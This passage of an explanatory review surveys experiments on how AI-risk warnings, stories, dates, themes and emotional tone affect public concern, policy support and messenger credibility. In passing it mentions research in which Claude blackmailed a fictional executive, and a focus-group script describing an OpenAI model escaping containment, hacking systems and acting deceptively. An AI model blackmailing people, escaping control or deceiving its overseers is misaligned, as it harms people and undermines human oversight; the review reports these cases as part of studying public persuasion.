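| Loss-of-control story | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts' views | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Eight-year-old analogy | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Goals taken literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The story scored highest on both concern and support for regulation, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for regulation). An experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting differences this large in support for regulation. People also spent longer on the story than on any other text, so its lead, if real, could come from the extra time.

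Overall, 79% of participants reported more concern and 81% reported more support for regulation. But there was no control group, and the questions were biased toward those answers. Participants could choose between three degrees of "more" but only one of "less", and most people would be reluctant to tell the author of a warning that it had no effect. A fifth of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family.

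A vivid scenario did no better with specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave AI experts one of four texts to read. One was an emotional near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The others were a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading.

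Participants' views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the scenario and the magazine article had similar effects. Participants rated Russell's text as the most convincing. One objected to the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews and may defend them against new arguments. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to test it. Of the 111 experts who took part, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't respond, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than most.

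Two even smaller tests asked participants to imagine being the American president and learning that China's AI had begun to improve itself and would soon control the country's armed forces. They then decided whether to order a military strike. In the first test, with 40 Americans, the scenario didn't detectably change attitudes to international cooperation on AI, which were already very favourable, averaging about 6 out of 7. In the second, 42 people from an online community interested in AI risk estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. Those who had read the scenario gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the estimates measure what people expect rather than what they support.

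In the first test, 90% of conservatives ordered the strike, against 20% of liberals facing the same crisis. The groups were tiny, but the result illustrates a risk of using frightening stories to build support for a treaty. Readers can agree that a danger is urgent and still want very different responses.

### Before and after a warning

Some researchers have measured opinions before and after a warning without comparing different tones. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

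The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only jump between the midpoints of the bands people chose from, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

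The average estimate rose the most, by 12 percentage points, among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, and none of them lowered theirs. It rose by only 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

It isn't possible to tell how much of this was due to the event, because there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also want to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

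The survey item closest to policy was a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. A person can strongly agree with this statement and still oppose any particular law, so Kestin and Soares measured concern, and perhaps salience, but not support for a policy.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a better comparison available. They mainly tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks". Participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such terms. The terms made little or no difference to how participants saw AI, which suggests that a storyteller gains little from this wording alone.

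A fifth group read a packet about the dangers of AI. It included an overview of catastrophic risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn the public, and research in which the AI model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. Hou and colleagues analysed the 97 people who passed a reading test, comparing their answers before and after reading the packet. The table also shows the four neutral groups, using the published averages. All three outcomes are on five-point scales.

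| Outcome | Change after the risk packet | Change after the neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The warnings made people more negative about AI, by about half a point compared with the neutral groups in each of the first two rows. The last row's slight drop in worry about losing control among people who read about catastrophe is misleading, because the surveys before and after the reading used different statements. Participants first judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and then extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings, who may well have become more worried than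 they otherwise would have been.

People who lose faith in safety testing might want stricter rules, or they might decide that rules based on testing are pointless. Under Witte's model, the second reaction is a real danger, but the survey had no question about policy, so it can't show which reaction was more common.

### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study on subjects other than AI, shows more directly how a story can make a danger feel close without changing what people support. It describes a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. Participants describe their circumstances, the system writes an opening scene, and they continue it while an AI suggests the next few words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, those who used the system to write about cuts to science funding imagined waiting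 14 months for a medical specialist because of the cuts. In the other, with 894 people, those who used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites imagined the attack disrupting their daily lives.

One comparison group read a ready-made text on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. The table shows how much higher the personal-story group scored, in standard deviations.

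| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the ready-made text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also used more sensitive questions in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, policy attitudes changed only among people who knew little about science funding.

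The ready-made texts are closer to what a campaigner would publish. One was about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, and the other was a scenario from a NATO workshop about a future satellite attack. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of what reading them did. The satellite scenario raised closeness by about

0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52 standard deviations,

but policy attitudes by only about

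0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13.

For the cancer story, the figures are 0.44 and −0.06. Reading a scenario about the future therefore seems to have made the danger feel much closer while barely changing what people wanted done about it. Writing their own scenario worked much better, at least for satellites. In the climate results, too, people who imagined their own disaster or wrote to a child changed more than those who received letters from 2050.

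An AI catastrophe is unfamiliar to many people, so it may be more like the satellite attack than like science funding. If so, writing personal stories about it could raise people's support for policy. But they would have to spend several minutes writing, and the effect might shrink as they heard more about the subject, as it did among the better-informed members of Soares's audience.

### From support to signatures

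Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to measuring whether a gloomy message about AI leads to political action. In late 2024 they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The statement wasn't a story and didn't mention catastrophe, so the experiment provides little evidence about vividness. It is more useful for understanding how agreeing with a message relates to acting on it.

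The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a Change.org petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about 3 points.

Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of that gap may be because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, when some people would have been in a hurry to finish. Battiston and colleagues also couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment can't show whether pessimism produced more real signatures.

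When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and might have outweighed the effect of one short text. Other messages about jobs have had mixed results. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which videos of AI doing the main task of workers' own occupations changed their support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for redistribution. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people who read that advanced AI might arrive sooner became slightly more anxious about work but hardly changed their views on what the government should do.

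The table shows which steps towards political action the AI studies measured.

| Study | People | Concern | Policy support | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | 1,794 | Yes | No | No |
| Roniger | 1,200 | Yes | Yes | Intentions only |
| Wilson | 100 | Self-reported change | Self-reported change | No |
| Field | 111 | Yes | No | No |
| Two crisis scenarios | 40 and 42 | No | In one of them | No |
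| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Yes | Global priority only | No |
| Hou and colleagues, risk packet | 97 | Yes | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | About jobs | Yes | Signatures, but not by group |

None of these studies tested *AI 2027*, *Slaughterbots* or a documentary, and none offered participants money to give away. Neither gap would be hard to fill. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) included real British petitions in the survey. After a conversation with an AI model, participants could sign by entering their name and email address, and could give 25 pence to the organisation behind the petition, to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to neither. Researchers could use the same method after showing one group a film about an AI disaster and another group a factual video on the same danger.

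Sample size is the harder problem. If 3% of people normally sign the petition, an experiment would need about 5,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. Putting the petition inside the survey should get more people to sign, which would make the same proportional increase easier to detect.

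## Experiments comparing distant catastrophe with nearer AI harms

Some campaigners on AI risk talk first about extinction, while others start with lost jobs or children who confide in chatbots, because they think a catastrophe feels too remote to move people. Several studies bear on this disagreement, though most tested headlines, slogans or short statements rather than stories. Messages about present harms seem to appeal to more people, but this may not be because the harms are closer in time. In an experiment that varied the date of a danger, an earlier date made little difference, and other results suggest that believability matters more.

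### Moving the date from 2060 to 2026

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI and work. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robots to replace people in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. Each group read a different date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group received no date. Participants then estimated when they and other people would lose their jobs, rated their worry, and said whether they supported measures such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

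According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the three forecasts taken together made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences. Earlier forecast dates generally had no more effect than later ones. The university's news release says people were slightly more anxious after reading earlier dates, but the abstract doesn't support that.

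Only the forecast for 2060, then 36 years away, significantly raised worry about losing jobs. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* points out that this worry concerned the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the later date more believable. Someone who reads that AI will replace nurses within two years may look around a hospital and dismiss the whole forecast. A later date might persuade the same person that the danger is real, and they might then start to worry about it and judge for themselves how soon it will come.

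Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation is a guess. The result could also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. One significant result out of three doesn't establish that 2060 worked better than 2026.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if people came to believe that the danger was close, because the dates participants read hardly changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. But a campaigner can't do much more than state a date and give reasons for it. Dates that sounded incredible in March 2024 may also sound less so now.

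Losing a job is very different from human extinction, and the texts had no characters or plot. Still, the result agrees with the climate research, in which making a threat feel closer rarely led people to do more about it. Setting a story like *AI 2027* only a few years ahead makes it more urgent, but the result also suggests that readers who find the date absurd may reject the rest of the story.

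### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that they draw attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and other problems that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

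Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with opening sentences, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject rather than style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

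The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, which was important because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
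| AI can cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible without consistently making present harms seem less serious. The only worrying result was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not replicate it. A calculation from that experiment's published p-values makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points implausible on any of the three ten-point ratings of present harms. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least immediately after people read a few headlines.

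People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of which headlines they read. They also thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened, which is strange, given that a catastrophe could include human extinction. Perhaps many people didn't take the catastrophe literally, or didn't picture it at all. A story might help with that, but an experiment using headlines can't test whether it would.

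In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" A survey respondent can rate both current and catastrophic AI risks 9 out of 10, but a legislature has limited time for debate, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to research on both runaway AI and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between individuals and institutions, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

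*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that as talk of extinction has spread, attention to present harms in policy and public debate has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This counts against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But interest in all aspects of AI grew over the same period, and present harms might have received even more attention if there had been less talk of extinction.

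Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition, but their article reports results only for the ratings of AI's effects. These results show that catastrophe headlines can raise concern, but provide little evidence about whether they change policy support or action.

### Ranking messages against one another

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which subject makes people want to act, a more practical question for a campaign. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and in October 2025 showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages each. In each set, people picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

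Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, as a parent might with a story about a child's attachment to a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas explain reactions to AI.

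Messages about weapons of mass destruction also raise the prospect of mass killing, yet they did better than messages about existential risk, which is hard to explain by death or scale alone. The difference could come from familiarity, since people know what weapons are and have seen what they do. Trippenbach and colleagues instead suspect that current worries about global security raised the score for weapons of mass destruction.

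Vividness didn't reliably help either. One of the mental health messages was a one-sentence, first-person story about an AI that was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. For jobs and children, plainly stated risks also did better than emotional storytelling. A single sentence can hardly absorb a reader, so these results are weak evidence about films or novels, but they are a reason not to assume that any personal story will beat a plain statement.

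This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so it can separate messages that would all get high marks on an ordinary rating scale. But it only ranks the messages, so it can't show how well any of them works. One of the six themes would come first even if none of them persuaded people. The study also had no control group, and it asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they often do badly. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. So even the top-ranked theme may not get many people to write to a legislator.

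The people who ran the test also have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors came from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The foundation has good reason to find out what works, but it also chose the wording of every message, and three sentences on extinction cover few of the ways to write about it.

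A British trial by Social Change Lab found a similar result for extinction. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder who favours messages about nearer harms, describes it as a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about AI's harms in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so the theme that did best in their study may only be the best of the six they tried.

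If the index gives the leading harm a score of 100 and scores the others relative to it, a score of 14 could still reflect only a small difference in what people would do. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a better measure, but the post gives only that overall figure, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That may explain why environmental harm led, since people can be angry with the owner of a data centre that uses up a town's water.

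### From present harms to future ones

A campaign can warn about more than one danger. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious, a consultancy that tests messages, recommends starting with familiar problems and ending with legislation. It ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like.

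The recommended message begins with present problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and threats to privacy. It then moves to an emerging problem, followed by future catastrophes that people might cause with AI or that AI might cause on its own. It ends with specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

In the first round, participants didn't find the catastrophic part plausible enough. The script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a recent event called the Hugging Face incident. As the script told it, an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never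 heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and the catastrophic part no longer struck people as fearmongering.

Menon and Zhang also explained their 2060 result in terms of belief. If both interpretations are right, catastrophe stories struggle partly because people doubt them, and a true story about a small incident could persuade people in a way that an invented story about a huge one can't. Participants in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other fiction. The script had admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and this didn't seem to spoil the effect.

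Dial tests help find the sentence at which an audience loses patience, and the discussion afterwards can reveal why. Conservatives, for instance, accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, while some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules. But Engagious can't show how much the incident changed opinion, because it compared different sessions rather than randomly assigned groups and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The summary gives no sample size or measured effects.

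The order is also largely untested. Engagious expected before it began that present harms should come first, and it does not report trying a script that opened with catastrophe. An experiment would need to present the same passages in different orders to show whether the order matters or whether people simply liked the content.

### What people signed

None of these message tests links the theme a person saw to a real political act by that person. The three-country petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues came closer, though its messages were about jobs rather than catastrophe. The pessimistic statement raised demand for political intervention but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. Willingness rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with an interval of about −1.7 to 3.3, so the increase was probably no more than half the increase in demand for intervention.

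The researchers couldn't match the roughly 320 real signatures to what each person had read, so it is unknown whether the statements changed the number of signatures. The signatures still show which kind of petition people were willing to sign, since participants could choose among one to protect workers from AI, one to promote AI, and one that asked for both.

| Petition | Share of people in the control group who said they would sign one | Share of real signatures |
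|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 36% | 52% |
| Protect workers | about 38% | 36% |
| Promote AI | about 27% | 12% |

People who actually signed favoured the balanced petition more than people who only said they would sign. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with more happiness, and less anger and fear, than the other petitions. On the whole, the people who signed were not looking for the most alarming text. Anger may still help to get signatures, because which petition people choose is separate from whether they sign at all.

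Older people may be an exception to the weak result for pessimism. Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by nearly 7 points among participants over 65, but they looked at about a dozen subgroups, so this result could be due to chance. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.

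### Would support won on near harms carry over?

Even if jobs and children are better subjects for a campaign, someone who is mainly worried about extinction could still object that the resulting laws would address the wrong problem. Retraining schemes help people who have lost work to AI, and age checks can keep children away from chatbots, but neither would stop a company from building an AI that it can't control. The LessWrong post describes a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre. The signatories didn't need to care how anyone tests AI models to get what they wanted.

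Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the spillover is "not automatic", and that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans. They hope that the response to a specific tragedy can include general rules. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, legislators might require companies to test all models before release, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers. Those rules would also help against larger dangers. The LessWrong post gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner partly attributed to online content. Her father's campaign was followed by the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of harm involved in her death. But the post's author says the argument's "least proven" claim is that such rules overlap with those needed for advanced AI.

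People who report worrying about one effect of AI tend to report worrying about others. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. But some people may give high ratings to everything, and the correlation doesn't show that making someone more worried about jobs would make them more worried about superintelligence.

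Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors in their data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because separate factors can still be correlated. In their first experiment, headlines about catastrophe also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, so some concern may spread from catastrophe to present harms. A campaign that starts with jobs needs concern to spread from present harms to catastrophe, which their tests of distraction did not measure.

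The evidence that warnings increase policy support is weaker than the evidence that they raise concern. Menon and Zhang's forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but did not increase support even for policies meant to address it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one. If warnings about jobs do little to increase support for policies on jobs, they seem unlikely to increase support much for rules on superintelligence.

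On the other hand, some policies for advanced AI may not need such transfer. In the first round of dial tests, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, likely voters preferred mandatory standards for advanced AI to every alternative offered. Both results come from organisations that test or promote such policies, and participants gave up nothing by agreeing. Still, the results suggest that people campaigning for testing and incident reporting could talk mostly about present harms, and would find it harder to get the public to see the issue as important than to get them to agree.

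That approach is less useful to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt to superhuman AI. A parent who wants safer chatbots has no obvious reason to support a halt, and few voters in the same poll preferred a ban on more powerful systems to mandatory standards. In Roniger's experiment, the fearful article raised support for a pause the most. Anyone who wants a halt probably has to convince people that the catastrophe could happen, even if that is harder.

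## Whether emotional warnings cost the messenger credibility

People who warn the public about an AI catastrophe could lose credibility in three ways. Their audience may find a frightening message harder to believe than a calm one. They may trust the speaker less, even if they accept the message. And they may ignore the next warning if a predicted disaster doesn't arrive. Researchers usually separate belief in a message from trust in its source. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), a study of how credible people find AI-written text, describes message credibility as a judgment about whether the content is true, which is narrower than trust in a person or a newspaper.

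Most of the experiments concern climate change. Scientists who recommended policies or admitted to being scared generally lost little or no credibility. Warnings about AI could damage the messenger's credibility more, because experts disagree about the danger and some of the people who give the warnings also sell the technology. But this prediction is based more on argument than on experiments.

### Frightening messages and doubt

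Many people believe the world is fair and orderly. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that dire climate warnings threaten this belief, and that some people protect it by denying or playing down global warming.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes one of a paper's two experiments. Forty-five people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the rest got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Both groups then watched two alarming videos about global warming. Afterwards, scepticism about climate change was 29% higher in the first group. The paper also found that strong believers in a just world became more sceptical after a dire message that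 offered no solution, but less sceptical after one that did.

With 22 or 23 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the 29% could be a fluke or a large overestimate. Feinberg and Willer later called their own studies underpowered in a replication plan written with two colleagues, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which proposes new tests with 6,860 people in total.

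Frightening messages can put off doubters, as the gloomy text did in the 63-country megastudy, whether or not belief in a just world is the reason. Politics may matter more than beliefs about justice. Leka and Furnham (2024), in *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, surveyed 502 European adults about both and found that political ideology was the most consistent predictor of climate scepticism. However, they did not test whether warnings make people more sceptical.

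If Feinberg and Willer are right, stories about AI catastrophe should provoke a lot of denial, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people who didn't deserve it. The best evidence on AI is less worrying. Readers found Roniger's fearful article less credible, but it still raised perceived risk the most. A message can be less believable and still persuade if what it describes is bad enough.

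### Scientists who recommend a policy

Scientists often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The sample was 1,235 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

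One of the researchers describes the results in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation. Participants found Wilson equally credible when he described new evidence, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

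This was a mild test because participants read only an advertisement for an interview and rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to make recommendations. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he recommended anything.

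Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested whether recommending a solution affects a scientist's credibility, using 2,453 Americans and four topics. The scientist either gave only information or also recommended a solution, which was controversial in some versions. The table shows how a controversial recommendation changed credibility compared with information alone. The figures come from the paper's later correction (Beall, Myers and colleagues, *Correction*, 2019), and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

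| Topic | Effect of a controversial recommendation |
|---|---|
| Flu | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.01 |
| Severe weather | +0.26* |

Controversy doesn't always harm the speaker, and for severe weather it seems to have helped. In Beall and colleagues' mediation analysis, the effects seemed to depend on the motives people saw in the scientist, especially whether they thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

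But in one study, people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individual behaviour or public policy needed to change. *Preregistration*, the plan for a megastudy of 20 ways to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists, cites that study along with others in which scientists gained trust by showing humility or stating their uncertainty. If that holds for AI, the *AI 2027* team may have protected its reputation by explaining that most of its members expected slower progress.

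A scientist's credibility may depend more on which policy they campaign for than on whether they campaign at all. Most American voters already favour mandatory safety standards for AI, so a computer scientist who asks for them probably risks little credibility. Asking for a worldwide halt to superhuman AI is closer to Wilson's call for nuclear power, because many people dislike the idea.

### Speakers who show their feelings

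A scientist can also break with convention by sounding frightened. For *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025), van Eck and van der Meer showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In the pessimistic version he wrote "I am extremely scared", in the optimistic version he expressed confidence that society could limit the danger, and in the neutral version he expressed no feelings. Each post also contained either a personal story about a heatwave that closed his children's school or official facts about heatwaves. The ratings below use seven-point scales.

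| Tone | Credibility | Emotional intensity | Perceived risk | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5.01 | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.10 |
| Optimistic | 5.02 | 3.98 | 4.80 | 3.99 |
| Neutral | 4.86 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.11 |

The frightened professor did not lose credibility. His credibility score was 0.15 points higher than the neutral professor's, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.35 (calculated from the published averages), so a meaningful loss is implausible. Readers found his post more intense, but they did not see more risk in climate change or become more willing to act.

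Credibility averaged 4.97 with both the story and the facts. The story also had no clear effect on perceived risk or willingness to act, though it was only a paragraph long. Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that scientists should match their tone to the format, showing emotion in a personal story and staying neutral when they give facts. The evidence for showing emotion in a story is weaker when the emotion is fear. Among people who read the story, the optimistic professor was rated more credible than the neutral one (5.18 against 4.70), but the pessimistic professor's rating didn't differ significantly from either.

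Anger may be riskier than fear. In *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023), a nationally representative sample of 2,046 people trusted information from angry climate researchers very slightly less than information from sad or unemotional ones. A second experiment with 1,219 people did not replicate the effect. But in König and Jucks's *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), participants who watched a scientific debate trusted a speaker less, and found what he said less credible, when he used aggressive language.

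The effect of a frightening warning on credibility may also depend on the recommendation that comes with it. In *Climate change or catastrophe?* (2024), 241 people read a made-up interview with a climate scientist who either used or avoided frightening language and gave either an abstract or a concrete recommendation. Frightening language did not harm the scientist's credibility when paired with a concrete recommendation, and the combination strengthened people's intentions to act. With about 60 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of credibility.

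Audiences seem to judge ordinary people more harshly for showing emotion. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments on climate change. In one, 865 people read a news article that quoted a teacher considering whether to have children in an uncertain world. Readers found it less appropriate for the teacher to be overwhelmed by fear or sadness than to be merely concerned, though they still found the overwhelmed response more appropriate than not.

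In another experiment, 1,200 people read about a mother who supported or opposed teaching climate change in schools. Adding that the issue made her cry lowered ratings of how appropriate her response was, even among people who shared her view. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings fell by 0.095 among those who shared her view and by 0.060 among those who didn't. Agreeing with her had a much larger effect, raising the rating by 0.28.

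These results are less damaging to campaigners than they sound, because people can find tears inappropriate and still believe the person crying. In an interview with the *Cornell Chronicle*, excerpted in Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*, Andrews said that the backlash seemed limited to the emotional person and that participants were no less worried about climate change. The article's headline goes too far, since the experiments show only that people view calm speakers more favorably.

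A third experiment, with 1,000 people, tested reactions to the journalist who had chosen to quote the teacher. Including a fearful or sad quotation changed ratings of the article's appropriateness by less than a hundredth of the scale, and did not significantly change the journalist's credibility. A filmmaker whose character panics about AI is in a similar position to the journalist, and may avoid the scepticism that a campaigner crying on camera would face. But Andrews and colleagues did not test fiction, and people might react differently to an author who invented the panic.

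### When the disaster doesn't come

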